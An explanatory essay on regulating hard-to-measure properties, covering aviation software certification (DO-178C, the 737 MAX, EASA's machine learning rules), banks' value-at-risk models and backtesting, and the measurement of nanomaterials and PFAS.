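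The figure is based on past accident rates. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. For new aircraft to do no worse, system failures could cause at most one accident in ten million hours. Regulators then made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and gave each an equal share, or 10^-7 / 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour.

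Engineers can check that hardware meets this limit without waiting a billion hours. Suppose a flight computer breaks down once in 100,000 hours, a rate the manufacturer can establish by running many copies. If an aircraft has two such computers and they break down independently, the probability that both break down in the same hour is 10^-5 × 10^-5 = 10^-10. Independence is a reasonable assumption for physical breakdowns if the computers have separate housings and power supplies, although nobody can prove it.

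Software fails because of mistakes that are present from the start, not because it wears out. A mistake causes a failure when a particular input triggers it, so two computers running the same program can fail at the same moment. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket lost both of its navigation computers within a tenth of a second of each other because they ran the same faulty code.

### Three billion hours of testing

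Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), examined whether testing could establish such a low failure rate for software. The two NASA researchers treated failures as random events. A program may always give the same answer to the same input, but the inputs during a flight are unpredictable. If it fails at an average rate of r per hour, the probability that it runs for t hours without failing is

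P(no failure) = e^(−rt).

Suppose testers see no failures and want to be 95% confident that the true rate is below r. The test must be long enough that a program with rate r would have only a 5% chance of getting through it:

e^(−rt) = 0.05, so t = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r.

Showing that a failure rate is below 10^-9 per hour would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one test system. Ten thousand systems would still need 34 years, and cost rarely allows more than ten systems. Running ten systems for a year without a failure would show only that the rate is below about one failure per 29,000 hours.

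Experience in service doesn't solve the problem either. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft, each flying 3,500 hours a year, would take about 170 years to reach three billion hours. Any change to the software would cast doubt on whether the hours flown before it still counted as evidence.

Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. One is to run tests faster than real time. This can work for a program that receives one input a day and processes it in a tenth of a second, but a flight control system receives ten or more inputs every second.

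The other shortcut is to fix bugs, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the curve. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing to find. Across the six programs in that experiment, the time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

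Reliability figures can still be useful for less demanding software. Testing for a limit of one failure in 1,000 hours takes only 3,000 hours. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that a company that only follows a standard in such a case may miss chances to reduce risk. But Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, agrees that engineers can scientifically justify only relatively modest levels of reliability.

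### Why separately written versions do not solve the problem

Some engineers hoped to apply the hardware calculation to software. Three teams would separately write versions of the same program, and the aircraft would follow the majority output. If each version failed on one input in a million, and the failures were independent, at least two versions would fail together on about 3 × (10^-6)² = 3 × 10^-12 of inputs. At one input per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. Testers could establish the failure rate of each version in about five weeks.

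Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a hypothetical missile defence system, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs. The average version failed on 0.07% of them. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on at most about 170 inputs, but they did so on 1,255. Different programmers had often made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

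Supporters of the technique attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of misdescribing it. Other teams' experiments confirmed the result, according to Butler and Finelli.

Several versions may still be safer than one, since the majority can correct any mistake that only one version makes. But nobody can calculate how much safer. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, testers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see it. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports new interest in the technique because language models have made extra versions cheap. That does not make the versions' failures independent, especially if the same model writes them all.

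### What DO-178 requires instead

The industry's answer was DO-178, a standard for developing aircraft software that first appeared in the early 1980s. An international committee wrote the current edition, DO-178C, and US and European regulators accept it as a way to comply with their rules. A company first works out the worst harm that a software failure could contribute to. This determines the software's level, and a higher level means more objectives to meet.

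The table compares the levels with the failure rates that regulators allow for aircraft systems. The fourth column applies the 3 / r formula to these rates.

| Level | Worst effect | Allowed rate per hour | Failure-free test hours needed | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10^-9 | 3 billion | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 10^-7 | 30 million | 69 |
| C | Major | 10^-5 | 300,000 | 62 |
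| D | Minor | 10^-3 | 3,000 | 26 |
| E | None | No limit | None | 0 |

Meeting all 71 objectives does not establish that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, and under the standard, engineers are not to use levels as failure rates in safety calculations.

DO-178 therefore mostly imposes process duties, but unlike a quality management standard such as EN 18286, it also requires evidence about the program itself. Developers must link each requirement to the code that fulfils it and to the tests that check it. An inspector can ask which requirement any piece of code serves, and if there is none, the developers must justify the code or remove it.

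### Test coverage of decisions

Developers must also measure how much of the code their tests exercise. At level A, they must achieve modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself.

Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that open after landing to help the aircraft stop. Opening them in flight can be disastrous. Suppose a simplified program opens them if the pilots have armed them and the wheels are either bearing weight or spinning.

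| Test | Armed | Weight on wheels | Wheels spinning | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Open |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Closed |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Closed |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Open |

At level C, test 1 is enough, because it runs the instruction that opens the spoilers. Level B also requires test 2, so that the tests cover both outcomes of the decision. Level A requires all four tests. Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the pilots have armed the spoilers, tests 1 and 3 only in the weight on the wheels, and tests 3 and 4 only in whether the wheels are spinning.

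Suppose a programmer accidentally reversed the last condition, so that the program treats stationary wheels as spinning. The program would still pass tests 1 and 2, but in test 3, which represents an aircraft still in the air, it would wrongly open the spoilers. The extra tests are practical because a decision with ten conditions needs as few as 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

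Coverage has a definition, a repeatable method and a threshold of 100%. But it is a proxy, because it measures how thoroughly the tests exercised the code, not how often the program will fail. It also cannot reveal that a requirement is wrong. In 1993 an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw with too little weight on one side and its wheels barely turning. The spoilers stayed closed for about nine seconds, as the design required. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died.

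### The safety record and its causes

Butler and Finelli warned in 1993 that disasters would almost certainly become more frequent unless developers of life-critical systems greatly changed their methods. Airliners now contain far more software but have become safer, with well under one fatal accident per million flights in recent years.

This record is good evidence that the whole system of aviation safety works, but weaker evidence for DO-178 in particular. Pilot training, cockpit warnings and accident investigations have also improved, and no comparable fleet has flown with software that companies developed less carefully. Experiments cannot show how much DO-178 contributes, because they can compare development methods only at failure rates high enough to observe.

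Software that passed these checks has contained dangerous mistakes. In 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 pitched up sharply near Perth because its software used data from a sensor that had failed years earlier. The crew landed safely.

The checks are expensive. At level A, someone other than the author must verify much of the work, and a small change to the code can require new tests and records. This discourages useful changes as well as careless ones.

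### The 737 MAX accidents

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a flight control function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two such sensors at a time. In both accidents that sensor gave false readings, and the code did what Boeing had specified, pushing the nose down repeatedly until the crew lost control.

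The main mistakes were in the hazard assessment and the requirements. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. Its simulator tests of this assumption left out the other alarms a faulty sensor would set off. Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail at low speed without properly reassessing the danger. If Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor, because the rules do not allow a single fault to cause a catastrophe.

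More tests of the code would not have corrected that rating. Under DO-178, the amount of checking depends on an early judgement about harm. The manufacturer makes that judgement first, much as a provider under the AI Act first judges its own residual risk. An outside authority can review it, but the US regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees.

### Machine learning in aircraft

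Two of DO-178's main checks, tracing to requirements and test coverage, do not work for neural networks. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain that a network's behaviour comes from its training data, so engineers cannot trace its individual parameters to written requirements. Every input also exercises all the artificial neurons to some degree, so a single test can produce 100% coverage and the measure loses its meaning.

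The AI Act leaves aircraft to aviation law but requires new aviation rules to take its high-risk requirements into account. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a first proposal in response on 10 November 2025. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A second proposal would connect these general rules to the existing rules for each field of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026.

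EASA proposes "learning assurance" in place of tracing code to requirements. Developers document where the training data came from, check that the data represent the conditions in which the system will operate, and test the network on separate data. They must also give an upper limit for how much worse the network could perform on new data. But EASA's guidance mainly sets objectives. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, points out that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods meet them. EASA had already commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find concrete ways to comply.

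Because of this uncertainty, EASA will at first accept machine learning only in software below levels A and B, and only if the network learns from labelled examples before it enters service. The restriction also makes statistical sense, because ten test systems could accumulate the 300,000 hours needed for level C in about three and a half years but would take 34,000 years to accumulate the hours for level A.

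EASA is nevertheless exploring more ambitious uses. In June 2026 it published draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which a human may be absent during the operation (EASA, 2026). EASA insists that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations.

The European body EUROCAE and the American organisation SAE are developing ED-324, the industry's own standard for machine learning. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (Jahn, 2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE (2026) still listed the standard as under development that month. The first edition would cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B.

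Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the US regulator, the FAA, has a more basic concern, which is that the draft emphasises how companies develop a network over how well the finished network performs. The FAA wants measurements of that performance, such as the network's expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. It has tried this approach on a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes. The software is level D, and the pilot can ignore its advice.

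## Bank capital rules based on the banks' own risk models

Aviation regulators could not test for the failure rate they wanted, so they controlled how companies wrote software. Bank supervisors in the 1990s also lacked a good measure of what they wanted to limit, which was how much a bank could lose on its trading. They let each bank calculate the risk with its own model and then compared the model's forecasts with the bank's actual results.

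### The 1996 amendment and value at risk

A bank's capital is roughly what it owns minus what it owes. A bank with assets of €100 billion and debts of €92 billion has €8 billion of capital, and it can lose that much and still repay its debts. Capital rules set a minimum that rises with the risk of the bank's assets. The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from major economies, agrees on these rules, and national authorities put them into effect.

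In 1993 the Basel Committee proposed a standard formula for market risk, the risk of losses from changes in market prices. Banks asked to use their own models instead. The Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) explains that banks could use either the standard method or their own models, if those models met certain conditions. American regulators required banks with large trading businesses to use their own models from January 1998 (Federal Register, 1996).

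The models calculate value at risk, which is the loss a portfolio should exceed only with a given small probability over a given period. If a bank's one-day value at risk at the 99% level is €10 million, the bank should lose more than €10 million on only one trading day in 100. Banks often calculate it by working out what today's portfolio would have gained or lost on each of the last 500 trading days. The fifth-largest loss is then roughly the 99% value at risk.

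The Committee fixed the 99% level, a period of ten trading days and a minimum of one year of data, but left most other choices to the bank. To get from one day to ten, a bank could multiply by the square root of ten, which turns €10 million into about €32 million. The bank then had to hold three times its average value at risk over the previous 60 business days, or about €95 million in this example. (If the previous day's figure was higher than that, it had to hold the higher amount.)

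Many banks objected to the multiplication by three, and some argued that their models were precise enough without it. The Basel Committee replied that extreme price changes are more common than many models assume, that the past is an unreliable guide to the future, and that models cannot adequately capture exceptional events. It considered a factor of three reasonable, but its overview contains no calculation that leads to that number.

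### Counting the days when the forecast failed

Supervisors checked the models by backtesting, which compares past forecasts with what then happened. Every quarter, the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996) requires banks to count the "exceptions" in the latest 250 trading days, which are the days on which they lost more than their one-day value at risk. This check is possible because a bank gets a new result every trading day, unlike an AI provider that chooses its own risk tier.

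A correct 99% model should have 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions on average. The actual number varies by chance. If each day is independent and has a probability p of an exception, the probability of exactly k exceptions is

P(k) = C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k),

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The table compares a correct model with one whose forecasts really cover only 98% of days.

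| Exceptions | Zone | Multiplier | Probability, correct 99% model | Probability, 98% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 6.7% | 17.7% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 2.7% | 14.8% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

A correct model has five or more exceptions about 11% of the time by chance. The 98% model stays in the green zone about 44% of the time. Moving the boundary would reduce one error and increase the other, so the Committee created a yellow zone for doubtful results. The multiplier normally rises in this zone unless the bank can show that its model is sound. This puts the burden of proof on the bank, whereas the EU's presumption of conformity puts it on the authority. The increase is meant to be automatic in the red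 zone.

The penalties work better than the error rates suggest. If a bank's results follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a 98% model gives a figure about 12% too low, but it also has more exceptions. If supervisors applied every increase in the table, the bank's multiplier would average about 3.32, compared with 3.05 for a correct model, so the bank would hold only about 4% less capital.

More data would make the test more accurate. With 1,000 trading days and a limit of 14 exceptions, only about 8% of correct models would fail and about 10% of models with 98% coverage would pass. But collecting that much data would take four years, and by then the bank would have a different portfolio and probably a different model.

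### Why the count misses large losses

A more serious weakness of backtesting is that the zones depend on the number of exceptions, not their size. A bank with a value at risk of €10 million that lost €11 million on one day and €500 million on another would have two exceptions, which would put it in the green zone. The Committee told supervisors to worry more about large exceptions, but it did not build their size into the multiplier.

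Some trading strategies also produce losses too rare for value at risk to include. Suppose a trading desk sells insurance against the collapse of large companies. It earns €100,000 on a normal day, but about once in ten years, or one day in 2,500, it loses €200 million. Because it makes money on 99.96% of days, its 99% value at risk is zero. Over ten days, the probability of the loss is still only 0.4%, so the required capital is zero too. About nine years out of ten would have no exceptions, and the year of the loss would almost certainly have only one. The model would pass every time, and it would be correct by the definition of value at risk.

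### Losses and capital in the financial crisis

From mid-2007, most banks' trading losses were "significantly higher" than the minimum capital the rules required for market risk, according to the Basel Committee's *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2009).

*The prudential regime for trading activities* (Financial Services Authority, 2010) reports that ten international banks had large losses totalling $240 billion between January 2007 and March 2009, about 160% of their average capital for market and credit risk. These losses are counted before profits. Every bank's capital covered its net loss, but the sample includes only banks that survived. The Financial Services Authority, then the UK regulator, concluded that capital requirements for trading had been too low.

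Value-at-risk models were only partly responsible for the losses. About $96 billion of the losses came from positions that, at the time of the loss, banks classified outside the trading book (the assets they hold for trading), where different capital rules applied. The boundary between the two sets of rules was also a problem, because it let banks hold less capital by choosing where to put an asset.

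The backtests showed that the models were failing, but only after the losses had begun. The Financial Services Authority found that exceptions rose sharply in August 2007, April 2008 and late 2008, and generally took more than a month to return to normal. Banks had fed the models data from calm years, so the models underestimated how far prices could move and how often they would fall together.

The Committee first revised the rules in 2009, adding two charges. "Stressed" value at risk uses data from a year of heavy losses, so a calm period can no longer lower the whole requirement. An incremental risk charge covers defaults and credit downgrades, which ordinary value at risk had largely missed. The UK regulator expected these changes to more than triple large banks' trading capital on average. The changes made banks safer, but the incremental charge is even harder to check than ordinary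 value at risk, because it uses a 99.9% level over one year and a correct model should therefore have one exception in 1,000 years.

### One portfolio, seventeen answers

Published accounts gave outsiders little help in comparing banks. Hay and Thal Larsen note in *Basel finds regulators fiddle bank capital too* that risk-weighted assets for market risk, which determine the capital requirement, equalled 10% of trading assets at BNP Paribas in December 2011 and 80% at UniCredit. UniCredit's assets may have been riskier, or its model may have been more cautious.

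The Basel Committee separated these explanations by giving every bank the same hypothetical portfolios. In the first exercise, with 15 banks, about a quarter of the variation came from supervisors, some of whom imposed higher multipliers than others (Basel Committee, *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk*, 2013). The Committee repeated the exercise with 17 banks in June 2013 (Basel Committee, *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)*, 2013). For the broadest portfolio, one bank's models implied capital of €6.3 million and another's €19.7 million. The range was the same when the Committee set every multiplier to three, so the difference came from the models.

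The Committee warned that imaginary portfolios show only how much results could vary in practice. Results often differed more for individual positions than for a mixed portfolio, where the differences partly cancelled out. But a threefold range is still large for a legal minimum, because a bank whose model gave the lowest figure could take three times as much risk with the same capital as a bank whose model gave the highest.

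### Honest disagreement and choices that save capital

Two banks acting in good faith can get different results from the same portfolio. Suppose one uses the last year of prices and calculates a value at risk of €5 million, while the other uses four years that include a market crash and gets €12 million. The rules allowed both periods, since the shorter one responds faster to new conditions and the longer one includes more shocks. When the Committee recalculated value at risk in the 2013 exercise with the same data period and the same rules for scaling and reading off the result, the variation between banks fell by only about a third.

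Some disagreement among banks' models is useful. If all banks used one model, a rise in measured risk could lead them all to sell the same assets at once and drive prices down further. The Committee therefore wanted less variation but did not try to eliminate it.

But a bank can also choose the short period because it saves capital, and the resulting figure would be the same. A supervisor would have to look for a pattern across the bank's modelling choices. If a bank made ten unrelated choices without regard to capital, it would pick the option that required less capital every time in only about one case in 1,000. Real choices are related, so such a pattern would justify questions but not prove bad faith.

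The timing of a change can also raise suspicion. After large trading losses in 2012, JP Morgan restated the value at risk of its Chief Investment Office using its 2011 method, according to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*. The restatement shows that the choice of method mattered, but not that the bank had changed methods to save capital. The Basel Committee's exercises do not reveal motives either, because the Committee did not judge which models were correct. Hay and Thal Larsen go further than the evidence when they call the variation "fiddling".

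### Expected shortfall, stricter approval and a floor

The Committee proposed a more thorough reform in its "fundamental review of the trading book". The main change was to replace value at risk with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. With 200 days of data, the worst 2.5% are five days. Suppose two banks had these losses on their worst days, in millions of euros:

| | Five largest losses | Smallest of the five | Average |
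|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 10, 11, 12, 13, 14 | 10 | 12 |
| Bank B | 10, 11, 12, 13, 154 | 10 | 40 |

Value at risk, which depends only on where the worst cases begin, is about the same for both banks. Expected shortfall is more than three times as high for Bank B, but it can include only losses that appear in the data or in the model's assumptions. Bank B's figure also depends heavily on one day, which makes it hard to estimate reliably.

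Supervisors would also approve each trading desk's model separately, so a good model for currencies could no longer hide a poor one for bonds. Each desk would have to pass a profit-and-loss attribution test, which compares the daily profit or loss calculated by its risk model with the figure from the bank's pricing systems. This test uses every trading day, so it can reveal a missing risk much sooner than a count of two or three exceptions a year.

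The Committee's later Basel III reforms added an output floor, which stops a bank's risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of the figure the standard formulas give. If the formulas imply capital of €100 million and the bank's models imply €50 million, the bank needs €72.5 million. The floor applies to the bank as a whole, so the bank can still use a very low figure for trading without adjustment if its models give high enough figures elsewhere.

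A capital floor limits banks' ability to measure their own risk only if its formula is independent of the banks. In the Basel Committee's second exercise, a "standardised" charge for certain complex credit products varied more between banks than the results of any of the models it was meant to support. The banks had calculated the charge using their own estimates of default risk.

### The reforms in 2026

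Countries have not adopted the package uniformly. The United States has rejected the output floor, which leaves the EU with difficult decisions about its own, according to *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026). The American rules on trading models are also less strict than the Basel version.

As of May 2026, the European Commission planned to start work later that year on permanent changes to the FRTB, to keep European banks competitive with American ones (Wilkes, 2026, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*). Banks received temporary relief in June, but it has done little to encourage them to use their own models (Bautzer, 2026, *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption*). The changes were not final in early December, when the Commission seemed likely to drop a planned discount on the standard formula (Wilkes, 2026, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final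 FRTB reforms*). The profit-and-loss attribution test may also change (Wilkes, 2026, *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end*).

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority proposed in July 2025 to apply most of the Basel reforms from January 2027 and the new rules on trading models from January 2028.

Bank of Montreal and UBS, which are already subject to the new rules, have both given up their own models for the standard formula (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*). Two banks are a small sample, but risk managers expect even the planned European reform to bring only a few trading desks back to internal models (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say*). A likely reason is that stricter tests make a model more expensive to maintain, while the floor limits how much capital it can save.

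### The case for internal models

Replacing models with simple formulas has a drawback, because the formulas ignore real differences in risk. Suppose a formula requires 8% capital for every corporate bond. A bank with €100 million in bonds from stable companies needs €8 million in capital, and so does a bank with €100 million in bonds from companies close to bankruptcy. Without manipulating any model, the first bank could sell its safe bonds, buy risky ones that pay more interest, and take far more risk with the same capital.

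Similarly, before the crisis, banks needed capital of only about 1.6% for certain mortgage-related securities with the top credit rating, AAA. By the end of 2007, six large institutions had marked theirs down by 20% to 80%, or roughly 12 to 50 times the required capital. The 1.6% was probably a standard charge rather than the result of a bank's model, since the Basel Committee's 2009 rules list the same figure for AAA securitisations under the standardised approach. A standard formula that underestimates a risk also does so for every bank, which encourages them all to buy the same assets.

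Internal models can account for hedges and diversification, and they give banks a reason to improve their risk management. In 1996 the Committee also defended backtesting, despite its limits, as better than relying purely on supervisors' judgement. That defence is reasonable for everyday losses, which happen often enough to show that a model is bad. It is much weaker for rare losses, because supervisors cannot tell a good model from one that merely suits the bank until the losses occur. A capital floor is most useful for these rare losses, provided that supervisors rather than banks supply the numbers behind it.

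## Nanomaterials and drinking water: rules that depend on a measuring method

In 2011 the European Commission defined nanomaterials, which consist of extremely small particles, by a property that laboratories could not reliably measure. But when the EU rewrote its drinking water law in 2020, it delayed some duties until a measurement method existed.

### The 2011 definition

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 18 October 2011 on the definition of nanomaterial* defines a material as a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre) in at least one dimension. Particles in a clump still count individually. The recommendation is not legally binding, but it gave EU legislators a common definition to use in later laws.

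The nanomaterial definition is the closest precedent for the AI Act's robustness duty, because the Commission knew that harmonised measuring methods did not yet exist. It wrote that different methods might not give comparable results, and that people should use the best available ones in the meantime. But the definition had a clear quantity to measure, particle size, and a threshold of 50%, while the AI Act has neither for robustness.

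Counting particles by number is difficult because most of a material's particles can make up almost none of its mass. Suppose 60% of the particles in a powder are 50 nm wide and 40% are 500 nm wide. If they are all spheres of the same substance, mass rises with the cube of the width, so the small particles' share of the mass is

60 × 50³ / (60 × 50³ + 40 × 500³) ≈ 0.15%.

The powder is clearly a nanomaterial, but a method that measures mass would show almost nothing but 500 nm particles. A small error in the measured mass would also greatly change the estimated number of small particles.

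The Commission allowed a proxy for dry powders, the surface area per unit of volume, because smaller particles have more surface for their volume. For spheres of diameter d it equals 6/d, which is 60 square metres per cubic centimetre at 100 nm, and a powder above that value counted as nano. The powder in the example has only about 12 square metres per cubic centimetre, so the proxy would not identify it as nano. The Commission therefore did not let companies use a low value to show that a material was not nano.

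The threshold had little scientific basis. Scientific advisers had suggested 0.15% of particles by number (unrelated to the 0.15% by mass above), but the Commission chose 50% because so many materials would have exceeded the lower figure. It also acknowledged that no scientific evidence supported 100 nm as the upper size limit. Since the definition depends only on size, even a perfect particle count would not show whether a material was dangerous.

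### Different sizes for the same powder

Linsinger, Roebben and colleagues (2012) at the JRC reviewed the available methods for measuring nanomaterials. They concluded that no single method was enough and that in some circumstances all of them failed, according to Chemistry World's *Report concludes that companies will need lots of methods to define nanomaterials*. None could distinguish individual nanoparticles from clumps. Electron microscopy gave the clearest results but was among the most expensive methods.

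The EU then funded NanoDefine, a four-year project to make the definition usable. *How reliably can a material be classified as a nanomaterial?* (Babick, Mielke and colleagues, 2016) describes how the project's laboratories tried 14 techniques on 15 materials. They measured the median width, which half of the particles fall below. A material is nano if its median is under 100 nm. The table gives some of their results for one barium sulphate powder.

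| Technique | Median width | Nanomaterial? |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge with refractive index detector | 24 nm | Yes |
| Electron microscopy | About 30 nm | Yes |
| Dynamic light scattering | About 75 nm | Yes |
| Small-angle X-ray scattering | About 103 nm | No |
| Particle tracking | About 200 nm | No |

The disagreement arises partly because particles clump together. A microscopist can pick out at least some of the particles inside a clump, while light scattering measures the movement of the whole clump.

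Electron microscopy also had problems. Results from three microscopes agreed to within 20% for only 8 of the 15 materials. For kaolin, a clay made of flat platelets, the microscopes gave a median size of about 125 nm, so it would not be a nanomaterial. But the platelets lie flat, so the images show their width and not their thickness. A surface measurement suggested that they were only about 48 nm thick, which would make kaolin a nanomaterial. Babick and colleagues concluded that nobody should classify a material by electron microscopy alone.

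The result also depends on how many particles are counted. If a technician measures 200 particles and finds that 55% are below 100 nm, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the true share could be below half. With 1,000 particles, the margin is about 3 points, and the material is probably a nanomaterial. Yet *Assessing particle count in electron microscopy measurements of nanomaterials* notes that EU regulatory guidance does not require any particular number.

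### The word "nano" on cosmetics

Cosmetics companies had to apply a definition before these results existed. Since July 2013, EU law has required them to put "nano" in brackets after the name of any nanomaterial in the ingredient list. The 2009 cosmetics law defined a nanomaterial as an intentionally manufactured material that is insoluble or biopersistent and has an external dimension or internal structure of 1 to 100 nm. According to Premium Beauty News, such older definitions continued to apply in their own fields until legislators updated them.

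The cosmetics law's definition set no minimum percentage of nanoparticles. Suppose 30% of the particles in a white pigment are smaller than 100 nm. Under the 2011 recommendation, the pigment is not a nanomaterial. Under the cosmetics law, even with perfect measurements, one company could label it because it contains nanoparticles, while another could leave the label off because most of the particles are larger.

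An inspector checking a label also had to get the particles out of the cream without breaking them up or making them clump. NanoDefine's *Final publishable summary report* describes procedures for titanium dioxide in sunscreen and aluminium oxide in toothpaste, but the project ran until 2017, four years after the labelling duty began. The researchers put the uncertainty of their mass-based results at 17% to 25% for particles of about 100 nm and smaller in one sunscreen. If a measurement of the median width were also uncertain by, say, 20%, a result of 90 nm could mean anything from 72 to 108 nm.

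The labelling duty still had some use without a measuring method. A company that buys a pigment sold for its tiny particles can tell without measuring them that it should label the pigment. Disputes are more likely over ordinary pigments and fillers that happen to contain many small particles, and over companies that deny what they have used. An authority that suspected a company of lying would have had trouble proving it.

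### Whether the definition produced the science

NanoDefine is good evidence that a legal definition can direct research. Its 29 partners from 11 countries designed a two-step procedure that uses cheap methods to sort the easy cases and more demanding ones for the rest. They also wrote a manual and built a software tool for choosing a method. Babick and colleagues describe the 2011 definition as a paradigm change that came without guidance on how to measure. Before the project, they write, laboratories had mostly compared their techniques on neat, round particles that were easy to measure.

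The field existed before the EU adopted its definition. Nanosight, a British company whose instruments count particles individually, grew by 70% a year for six years, according to Chemistry World, mostly before 2011 or soon after. The EU could also have funded the same research without a definition. The definition's main effect was probably to change what researchers tried to measure. Industry had long specified powders by volume or surface area and had little reason to develop a reliable way to count particles until regulators wanted one.

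The research did not fully solve the problem either. NanoDefine organised trials of eight methods across several laboratories and found only some of them fit for purpose. The JRC later warned, in a statement reproduced in CosmeticOBS's *How to select the best technique to identify nanomaterials*, that no available technique suits all materials.

The Commission had promised to review the definition by December 2014. The review lasted from 2013 to 2021, according to the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 10 June 2022 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022). The new version keeps the 50% threshold but covers only solid particles. The European Commission (2022) also deleted the option of a threshold as low as 1% in special cases, partly to make different laws more consistent.

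The surface-area proxy is now used to exclude materials rather than include them. A material with less than 6 square metres of surface per cubic centimetre, the figure for spheres 1,000 nm wide, does not count as nano. The powder in the earlier example has 12 square metres per cubic centimetre, so a company could not exclude it this way and would still have to count the particles.

### Limits on PFAS in drinking water

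PFAS are a large family of synthetic chemicals, often called "forever chemicals" because they break down extremely slowly. The European Union's Drinking Water Directive, *Directive (EU) 2020/2184 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020), limits "Sum of PFAS", which covers 20 listed substances, to 100 nanograms per litre and "PFAS Total", which covers the whole family, to 500 nanograms per litre.

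Only the limit for PFAS Total depended on a method, as it was to apply once the Commission had issued technical guidelines for measuring it. Microplastics have no limit. Countries must monitor them only after the Commission has adopted a method for measuring them and then added them to a "watch list" of substances that cause concern.

| | Method due | Method arrived | Start of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
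| Sum of PFAS | 12 January 2024 | 7 August 2024 | 12 January 2026, even without guidelines |
| PFAS Total | 12 January 2024 | 7 August 2024 | 12 January 2026, if the guidelines existed by then |
| Microplastics | 12 January 2024 | Adopted 11 March 2024, published 21 May | When the Commission adds them to the watch list |

The PFAS guidelines were almost seven months late but still arrived 17 months before the two limits were due to start, so neither limit was postponed. The directive did not require water suppliers to monitor the two PFAS values until January 2026, though countries could set their own limits earlier. Countries also had to investigate substances without a limit if they suspected a danger to health, and to ban or restrict any water supply that was potentially dangerous. This general duty protected people in the meantime, but it was harder to enforce than a numerical limit because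 an authority had to show that the water was dangerous.

Since January, EU countries have had to monitor PFAS in drinking water and report the results, the EU's first systematic monitoring of this kind, according to The Brussels Times' *EU takes historic step to confront PFAS contamination in drinking water*. If a supply exceeds the limits, they may have to close wells or add treatment, EUbusiness reports.

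### Guidelines without an accurate method

Laboratories can check one of the two PFAS limits much better than the other. For the 20 listed substances, the European Commission's *Technical guidelines regarding methods of analysis* (2024) recommends a European standard that several laboratories had tested together. In a survey of expert laboratories, uncertainty averaged between 18% and 39%, depending on the substance, within the 50% that the directive allows.

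For PFAS Total, the Commission recommends three proxy methods and states that none of them can accurately quantify it:

- One converts many PFAS into a few acids that laboratories can measure. Some PFAS do not convert, so the result is often too low.
- Another measures the fluorine in substances extracted from the water. It misses less but also counts fluorine from other chemicals.
- The third searches for large numbers of compounds with a mass spectrometer, but the amounts are only rough and the analysis relies partly on expert judgement.

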